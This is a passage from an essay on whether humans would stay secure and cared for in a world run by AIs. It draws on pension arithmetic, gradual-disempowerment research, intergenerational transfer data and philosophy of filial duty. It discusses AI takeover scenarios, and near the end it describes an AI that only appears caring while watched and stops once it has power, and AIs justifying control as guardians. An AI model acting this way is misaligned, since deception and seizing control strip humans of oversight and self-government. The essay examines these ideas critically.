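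Carlsmith doubted whether law would hold once AIs had most of the hard power. A commenter replied that AIs might never unite against us. Clever people could probably defeat everyone else if they joined forces, the commenter argued, but they have never tried because they have different interests and do not think of themselves as one group.

AIs would not have to unite to exclude humans from their law. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It's online supplement to a book about the danger of superintelligence, gives the example of a farmer who takes eggs from his hen without making his neighbours think he would steal from them. AIs might likewise respect one another's property and ignore ours. They might also be able to check whether another AI was honest by inspecting its mind, so they wouldn't have to judge by how it treated humans.

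But the hen never owned anything under human law, whereas people already own most of the world. AIs that joined the existing system would have to remove human owners from registers that also recorded the AIs' own property. A second example in the supplement fits this better. It imagines a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require the human inhabitants to obey them. Nobody would expect the mice to stay in charge for long, even though the law favored them from the start.

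Assadi could answer that mice cannot talk, sign contracts or sue. Parties that can do these things do not usually rob each other just because one is more sophisticated, and he points out that Amazon does not rob a man who sells ice cream on the beach. But the ice cream seller is also protected by a state that is stronger than Amazon. If AIs held most of the power, pensioners would have only other AIs to protect them.

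History gives some support to both sides. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with the Portuguese because they could not recover their loans if a borrower went to prison. The seizures damaged trust in property, as Assadi's argument predicts, but the Inquisition continued. In another online discussion, a critic of Hanson noted that European colonisers took land from native peoples even while fighting one another. Assadi accepts that the colonists who destroyed Tasmanian society may have gained by it. He thinks AIs would be most likely to behave this way if humans suddenly met a separate and very powerful AI society.

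Horses show what can happen to workers nobody needs. When cars replaced them, Hanson writes, most horses could not have earned their keep. They had no votes to demand support with and no savings to live on. People have votes and savings, so they are better placed, but anyone who owned nothing in Hanson's world would be in much the same position as the horses unless the state or a charity helped.

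AIs could also ruin people by lawful means. A commenter on *Chalmers Reply #2* imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove the oxygen from the air because it rusts metal and feeds fires. They would pay for the oxygen of everyone already alive, but anyone born later would have to buy it at the market price. The law would apply equally to humans and AIs, and no living person would lose anything. But parents might not be able to afford the air their children would need, which would be close to BARRED BIRTHS.

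### When the rent rises faster than the pension

A pensioner can also lose her home without any change in the law, a danger Hanson calls being outbid by the rich. If other people grow richer, most goods do not become harder to buy, but houses with a sea view do, because their supply is limited.

Marta, the engineer whose work AIs took over, now lives on a pension and spends a fifth of it on rent. Suppose the economy grows by 30% a year and rents rise just as fast. If her pension is a fixed sum, the share of it that goes on rent after t years is

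0.2 × 1.3^t

This reaches 1, her whole income, after about six years.

Now suppose she lives on capital instead. It earns 30% a year and she spends 5% of it a year, so both her capital and her budget grow by 25%. The share that goes on rent is then

0.2 × (1.30 / 1.25)^t

This also reaches 1, but only after about 41 years. The table adds a pension that pays her a constant share of everything the economy produces:

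| Marta's income | Yearly growth | Rent's share after 6 years | Rent takes everything after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed sum | 0% | 97% | About 6 years |
| Capital earning 30%, of which she spends 5% | 25% | 25% | About 41 years |
| A constant share of the economy's output | 30% | 20% | Never |

In the first case, Marta would lose her home even if the AIs kept their promise in full. Linking her pension to average prices might not help much, because AIs could make most goods cheaper while land became more expensive. Growth of 30% a year would be extraordinary by past standards, but Hanson thinks a robot economy might double every month. At that rate, her fixed pension would last about ten weeks.

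Owning capital protects Marta for longer, but not forever, because she spends part of her return while AIs can reinvest all of theirs. If everyone lived as she does, humanity's share of the world's capital would halve about every 18 years and fall to about 2% of its original level after a century. Hanson thinks modest savings now and secure property rights later could keep many of our descendants alive. Larger savings help. With two and a half times as much capital, Marta could have the same budget by spending 2% of it a year, and could pay the rent for about 104 years.

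A constant share of output would solve the problem. Moravec's tax might provide one, as long as someone could still collect it. Marta would also be safer if she owned her house, because she could refuse to sell it, but her children would need houses too.

All this assumes that AIs want the land where people live. Hanson points out that rivals with different tastes are easier to live beside, because people who love mountains do not bid for sea views. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, he describes a future run by "ems", computer copies of human brains, which live in a few dense cities and leave most of the Earth to ordinary humans. If AIs inherit our tastes, as some people hope, they are likely to compete with us more for the things we like best, though they will want electricity whatever their tastes.

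### Losing influence without any crime

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society even if no AI plotted against them. Economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight wars. For over a century, about 60% of national income in the United States has gone to workers. If AIs did the work, most of that money would stop going to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

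Governments would also need people less. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state living on taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure its citizens had a say. Moravec's pension would come from such a tax, so the change that made it affordable would also weaken the people who depended on it. They could try to protect themselves politically, but companies that profited from AI could use their wealth to influence voters and governments.

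Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than now, while their share of decisions and resources shrinks. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art now spreads more widely than ever but who have little influence over the states they live in. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get even necessities because AIs outbid them for land and energy. PENSION is a case of relative disempowerment, and Marta's rent shows how it could become absolute without anyone choosing this.

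*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper, estimates that this danger is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AIs with the wrong goals. It suggests that people could deal with the problems as they arise. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and AIs that shared our goals might achieve them better than we could.

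Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could correct the problems as they arose, because firms and governments that kept humans in charge would fall behind those that did not. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while people are losing power. People who could still vote might interrupt that progress, and polls on superintelligence suggest that many voters would like to, but their success may depend on acting while governments still need them.

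Another proposal is to give everyone a personal AI that represents their interests. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) thinks this would help a little but not enough, because states and corporations pursue goals of their own and would have AIs too. *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals* describes a citizen with one old model facing a government with tens of thousands of better ones, and predicts that the government would talk the citizen's AI into whatever the government wants.

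### Whether comfortable sidelining is a wrong

Suppose none of this goes badly, so the law holds, pensions keep up with rents, and people live well but decide nothing important. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* summarises three ways the philosopher Adam Bales thinks AIs could disempower people. They could dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by making it harder to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by taking the main part in deciding humanity's future. At its best, PENSION involves only disenfranchisement.

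The paper defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that people can have it at one level and lack it at another. By this definition Marta might control her own life better than before, with excellent doctors and all the time she wants, while having no say in where her society is going. The defenders of PENSION are right that this could be a good life, though it would last only as long as others chose to keep paying her.

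Whether anyone has wronged her depends on how she lost her influence. AIs or their owners clearly wronged her if they took away her vote, but perhaps nobody did if her neighbours just found better advice elsewhere, as with the cobbler who lost her customers to a better one. But governments have a duty to keep their citizens able to govern themselves. If a government's human officials saw this ability declining and did nothing, they would be wronging those citizens, even if every company and every AI had obeyed the law.

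Older people today also lose influence, but much less, because they keep their votes and politicians compete for them. Young voters also expect to need pensions themselves, whereas AIs would have no such stake in how society treats retired humans. Hanson's ems are a partial exception, because their minds would become inflexible after a career of a century or two and they would retire too. He thinks they would then be humanity's allies in keeping society stable. However, ems might think a thousand times faster than people do, so a few of our years could hold a few thousand years of their history. Protections for retirees would have to last through all of that history, which is longer than pension funds have usually lasted.

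Retired people can also change their minds. A couple who move abroad and come to dislike the government there can move again or go home. In PENSION, AIs run every country, so people who regretted the arrangement would have nowhere else to go and could change it only if the AIs let them.

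## Care for the older generation, and whether AI would owe it

If AIs ran a world that people could neither leave nor change, people's welfare would depend on how well the AIs looked after them. Many children care for parents who can no longer do anything for them, which seems to offer some reassurance. But not all children do, and their reasons may not apply to a machine that a company built to make money.

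### Which way resources flow between generations

Most old people get little money from their children. Mason and Lee (2018), in *Intergenerational Transfers and the Older Population*, used the National Transfer Accounts, which estimate how much people of each age consume and earn, and what pays for the difference. In 2011, Americans aged 65 and over consumed an average of $58,700 each and earned $12,000. Public programmes covered a little over a third of the gap, and income from assets covered the rest. Families covered none of it, because older people gave their relatives more than they received. Even people over 90 gave their children about $3,000 a year more than they got back, not counting inheritances.

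In the 29 countries with recent data, private transfers, which come mostly from family, never covered more than a third of the gap. In 15 of them the figure was negative, which means that older people were giving more than they received. These examples show the range:

| Country and year | Public programmes | Family and other private transfers | Assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 2010 | 35% | 28% | 38% |
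| China, 2007 | 56% | 20% | 25% |
| United States, 2011 | 37% | −5% | 68% |
| Thailand, 2011 | 8% | −22% | 113% |
| Sweden, 2006 | 108% | −13% | 6% |
| Brazil, 1996 | 108% | −38% | 30% |

Family support can also disappear quickly. In the early 2000s, Thai families still covered about a third of the gap.

The accounts leave out unpaid work, such as the hours a daughter spends bathing her father. But *Scoping Review*, a survey of 75 studies from 25 countries, covered practical and emotional support as well as money, and still found that in many developed countries help flows down the generations more often than up. Younger people do support the old through taxes that fund pensions and health care, which they have to pay whether or not they love their parents.

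Food also flows from older to younger among the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. For *Inclusive fitness and differential productivity across the life course determine intergenerational transfers* (2015), Hooper, Gurven and colleagues recorded what 1,254 people in eight communities produced and who ate it, over an average of 14 months. Mothers in their thirties gave their children a net 1,042 calories a day, and fathers in their thirties gave a net 1,737. Mothers clearly received more than they gave only in their seventies, and fathers never clearly did. Grandfathers in their seventies were still feeding their grandchildren.

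*The importance of elders*, a paper on human evolution, describes adults as passing on to their own children the help their parents gave them. This is a problem for anyone who expects AIs to look after us because children look after their parents. An AI that copied the usual human pattern would give most of its resources to the next generation of AIs.

### Abuse, abandonment and killing

About one in six people aged 60 and over living in the community suffered some form of abuse in the past year, according to WHO's *Abuse of older people* (2024). In nursing homes and similar institutions, two in three staff said they had abused a resident within the year. A study described in WHO's *Abuse of older people on the rise* (2017) combined 52 studies from 28 countries and reached a similar overall figure. It found that 11.6% of older people had suffered psychological abuse, 6.8% financial abuse,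 4.2% neglect, 2.6% physical abuse and 0.9% sexual abuse. WHO's definition covers any relationship in which the older person would expect to trust the other, so the abusers are not only their children.

Some societies have customarily killed old people. Simmons, in *Aging in Primitive Societies*, surveyed 71 peoples around the world and found reports of such customs in nearly a third of them. Abandonment was also fairly common, especially among peoples who had to keep moving to find food. Relatives often left the old person with water, food, fuel and a lighted fire. Many families considered a quick death kinder than abandonment, and some old people demanded it as their right or chose which child would carry it out.

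Sokolovsky, in *Status of Older People*, warns that Simmons's 1945 book on the subject has serious methodological flaws. But a later worldwide survey by the anthropologist Anthony Glascock also found that killing old people was far from rare among societies. About a fifth of the societies surveyed killed some old people, and 84% treated some of them unsupportively. These figures are shares of societies, so they do not show how many old people were killed or treated this way. Many of the same societies also supported their old people. They distinguished between those who were still capable and those who struggled with basic tasks, and were much more likely to neglect or kill the second group.

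Simmons found no evidence that people care for their elders by instinct, as they may for their children. People learn to do it from their culture, and he thought they could lose the habit. In his view, old people were safest when the young needed them. Owning property also protected them, because others would enforce their property rights even when they were frail. The anthropologists Pamela Amoss and Steven Harrell similarly proposed that old people's position depends on what they contribute, how much support they need and how far they control things that others want.

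Care for the old is therefore common, but parents cannot count on it. Where most old people live decently, it is because of savings, pensions and law as well as affection. In PENSION, humans would contribute nothing to the economy and would depend on legal protection that might not last. They might also look very frail to the AIs. Simmons noted that societies draw the line between useful and useless old age in different places, and an AI that judged people by its own abilities might class even healthy thirty-year-olds as useless.

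### Why grown children owe their parents anything

People generally condemn children who neglect their parents, but philosophers disagree about why care is owed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Filial Obligation* first discusses the debt theory, which holds that children must repay the money, time and effort their parents invested in them, whether or not the parents need it. Most philosophers who discuss the theory reject it. *Duties to Aging Parents* gives two common objections: nobody owes repayment to people who were only doing their duty, and young children have no chance to refuse what their parents give them.

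A debt would also be a poor basis for lifelong care from AIs. Suppose a company spends $2 billion developing an AI, which then earns the company $5 billion after running costs. The AI has repaid its makers and owes them nothing more. It never owed anything to Marta, the engineer who lost her work to AIs, unless she invested in the company.

Jan Narveson offers a different argument, that children should repay their parents because this makes it worthwhile for people to invest in children. An AI would have a similar reason to treat people well while it wanted them to keep building AIs, but this reason would disappear once AIs could build their own successors.

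Gratitude fits family life better than debt because it is a response to goodwill and doesn't require a fixed repayment. The philosopher Fred Berger discusses parents who give their child every advantage only to protect the family's social position. The child benefits but does not owe them gratitude. A company that builds an AI purely for profit is much like these parents, although some of its engineers might care about the AI for its own sake. Berger also thinks gratitude cannot require someone to give up control of their own life. So a grateful AI might owe people help, but not permanent service.

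In *What Do Grown Children Owe Their Parents?*, first published in 1979, Jane English (1992) argues that grown children owe their parents nothing. She says that parents' sacrifices tend to create love, and that a grown child's duties are those of a friend. On her view, how much children should do depends on what their parents need and what the children are able to give, and the duties end if the love ends.

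The philosopher Simon Keller objects that growing apart from your parents does not excuse neglecting them. If friendship were the only basis for care, an AI could give this excuse, because within a few years it might become so much more capable that it had little in common with the people who once enjoyed its company.

Keller's own theory concerns special goods, which parents and children can get from almost nobody but each other. Children ought to provide such a good if a parent needs it, they can provide it, and the parent has given them special goods too. Regular contact with one's own child is an example. Nursing can also become a special good in a society where only the children will provide it.

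Under this theory, the AIs in PENSION might owe humans a great deal. Only they could supply people with food or medicine, so almost everything people needed would be a special good. Humans, for their part, gave AIs language and existence, which nothing else could have given them.

But Keller says these duties arise within a reciprocal relationship. Brynn Welch replies with the case of a woman with dementia who can no longer give her wealthy daughter anything. If both sides must keep giving, the daughter owes her mother nothing, which seems callous. Welch thinks the daughter should provide the care out of gratitude for what her mother once did. On this view, AIs might still owe something to the people who helped create them, but people born into PENSION would never have given the AIs anything.

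The Confucian tradition offers a broader basis for duties to parents. Manyul (2014), discussing an essay by the philosopher Cecilia Wee, explains that these duties combine gratitude with a relationship in which parents guide their children, who revere them. Children should express this reverence through the proper rites, so paying their parents' bills is not enough. Philosophy Break quotes a classical text praising the man who "does not forget those to whom he owes his life".

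In the discussion that followed, a commenter noted that Confucians extend much the same attitude to ancestors, elders, official superiors and people who held an office before them. AIs could therefore revere humans as predecessors without treating every human as a parent. However, an official usually honours a predecessor after taking over the office, so AIs could likewise honour humanity sincerely while leaving people no say in anything.

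### Who an AI's parents would be

A child usually has one or two parents, but many people contribute to an AI. Engineers design it, investors pay for it, contractors rate its answers, and millions of people wrote the text it learned from. In the discussion of Wee's essay, another commenter quotes the philosopher Philip Ivanhoe, who thinks that raising a child creates a stronger bond than procreation does. By this standard, the people who trained and corrected the AI have the best claim to be its parents. A writer whose old blog posts are in the training data has a much weaker claim, since Berger's account of gratitude does not cover accidental benefits. A Tsimane' farmer whose words never reached the internet has no claim, though AIs might displace her too.

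People outside the company that built an AI might not want it to feel like its makers' child. Children are supposed to put their own parents first. A powerful AI with the same loyalty might look after a few thousand employees and shareholders at the expense of everyone else.

Human children do not owe special duties to other people's parents either. They help old strangers through taxes and charity because some people need help and others can give it. The same reason could apply to AIs, whoever made them, if AIs can have duties. If they cannot, it applies to the people who own and direct them.

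Displacement can add another reason to support Marta, one that does not depend on her having been anyone's parent. AIs and their owners may cause the loss of income that leaves her in need, whereas children do not make their parents grow old. The AIs and their owners would owe her compensation for anything they seized. Even if they won her customers fairly, a government could reasonably tax their profits to support her.

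### Gratitude or grievance for being made to serve

AIs might think humans owe them something. In an extract kept by Elon University, the journalist Charles Platt compares people in Moravec's future to slave owners whose servants never complain and are always eager to please. Platt presents this as part of a life of comfort and plenty, but a servant with feelings of its own could resent it.

Welch argues that children owe no gratitude to parents who come to treat them merely as a means to an end. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that people who created conscious robots would have a special duty to them, much like a parent's duty to a child, because they would be largely responsible for the robots' welfare. MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015) repeats his example of Frankenstein's monster, who promises to be mild and docile if his maker will also do his part. *The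 Endless Umbilical Cord* argues that parents' obligations last for a child's whole life, because creating children exposes them to lifelong risks. If the same is true of makers and conscious AIs, people who built one to look after them in old age would have a lasting obligation to look after it too.

Farmers who had a son because they needed help in the fields would not be entitled to beat him or keep him there for life, even if he would not otherwise exist and his life was good. The same reasons would not entitle a company to mistreat an AI it made for its services. Wanting a child for a purpose is not always wrong, because those farmers might also love their son and let him leave. How people treat someone they have created matters more than why they created them. An AI that could never refuse work would have a stronger complaint than one that could, even if both had the same makers and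 the same purpose.

Designers might avoid complaints by making an AI that wants only to serve. Its contentment would be poor evidence that they had treated it well, since they would have chosen what made it content. But if the AI felt nothing, nobody would have wronged it, and it would have no reason for gratitude or resentment.

Even a justified grievance would not give AIs the right to displace everyone. A son whose parents exploited him has the right to leave home and demand his wages, but not to burn down the village. Most of the people AIs might displace had no part in making them or in deciding how companies used them.

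### Care built in by design

No account of filial duty gives everyone a secure claim on an AI's care, but designers might build an AI that cares about people anyway. In his 1999 book *Robot*, Moravec compared the support that tame superintelligences would give humans for a while with caring for elderly parents.

In a 1995 interview, part of which Elon University also keeps, Moravec had described how such care might develop. People would first buy robots to clean their houses, then robots that could learn, and then robots with pleasant personalities and "nothing but your best interests at heart", because they had been programmed that way. The next generation would be intelligent enough to explain why you should not do something you wanted to do, "because it loves you". Moravec thought people would like these machines. Some old people whose children have taken away their car keys might have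 doubts about a robot that tells them what they shouldn't do.

Human care, like an AI's, has causes that the carer did not choose, which is one reply to the objection that programmed love is not really love. If Simmons is right that people learn to care for their elders, parents and neighbours instil this in children, partly for their own benefit. A woman who knows that her parents brought her up to be dutiful may still be glad to visit them, and few people would call her affection fake.

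The main difference is control. Parents influence their children, but so do friends, books and chance, and many children reject what their parents taught them. Designers might be able to shape almost everything an AI wants. Its care would seem more like the daughter's if it could learn how and why people gave it these feelings, question those feelings, and still want to keep them. But an AI that was free to question its feelings might decide to give them up.

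How much a machine's feelings matter depends on what a person needs. If Marta is 85 and needs help getting out of bed, she may not care why the machine is gentle. Many staff in institutions admit to abusing residents, so a machine that never lost its temper would be a great improvement for many people. But if she wants somebody to be glad that she is still alive, a machine without feelings can't give her that, however well it behaves.

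Designed care would also have to be dependable. Developers cannot write love directly into an AI, so they reward behaviour that looks caring. The AI might learn to care about people, or it might learn only to look caring when someone is checking. A son waiting for an inheritance may visit his mother as often as one who loves her, and a caring AI could be similarly hard to tell from a pretending one until the pretender had enough power to stop.

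Even an AI that cared sincerely could change. A company could retrain it to serve paying customers first, or AIs could design successors that cared a little less. Families fail their parents too, but they do not all fail at once. If one daughter stops visiting, other people's daughters carry on, and her father may still have neighbours and a pension. By contrast, suppose a single AI system looks after everyone and there is a 1% chance each year that it permanently stops caring. Over 50 years, the chance that it stops is

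1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

In any given year, this system would be much less likely to fail a given person than human carers are today. But if it did fail, everyone would lose their care at once, and nobody would be left to step in. Several independent AI systems would be safer, as long as their training did not give them all the same faults.

### Whether kindness makes a takeover acceptable

If AIs took control without asking, caring perfectly for humans afterward would make the takeover less bad but not acceptable. The same is true of a son who moves into his healthy mother's house, takes her bank card and starts running her life. He cooks well, never shouts at her and manages her money better than she did, so she may end up healthier and richer. He has still wronged her, because she could make these decisions herself and never agreed to let him. But he has done her much less harm than a son who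 takes the card and lets her starve.

AIs might reply that they are more like a son whose mother has advanced dementia. He may take over her affairs without her agreement, and people would blame him if he did not. If AIs' abilities exceeded ours by as much as his exceed hers, perhaps they could do the same for us. But the son is justified because his mother can no longer manage her own life, not because he would manage it better. Being brilliant with money does not entitle an accountant to take charge of her neighbour's savings.

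The AIs' case would be stronger in an emergency. If people were about to start a nuclear war, an AI that took control to prevent it would be like a passenger who grabs the steering wheel when the driver faints. But the passenger should give the wheel back once the driver recovers. Courts can remove a guardian who abuses the role, but if AIs controlled the courts as well, people would have to trust the AIs to judge when the emergency was over.

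Care does not make ordinary succession acceptable either. A man whose children moved abroad and never write to him has good reason to be hurt, but he would not conclude that their generation has no right to live in the world after he dies, since they have taken nothing from him. If a son took his father's house, being attentive would not make up for it.

If people could not prevent an AI takeover, it would still matter a great deal to them whether the AIs cared about them. This gives people a reason to design AIs that care about them even if they never intend to hand over control. But such AIs might make people less cautious, since people are more likely to give power to a machine that seems to love them.
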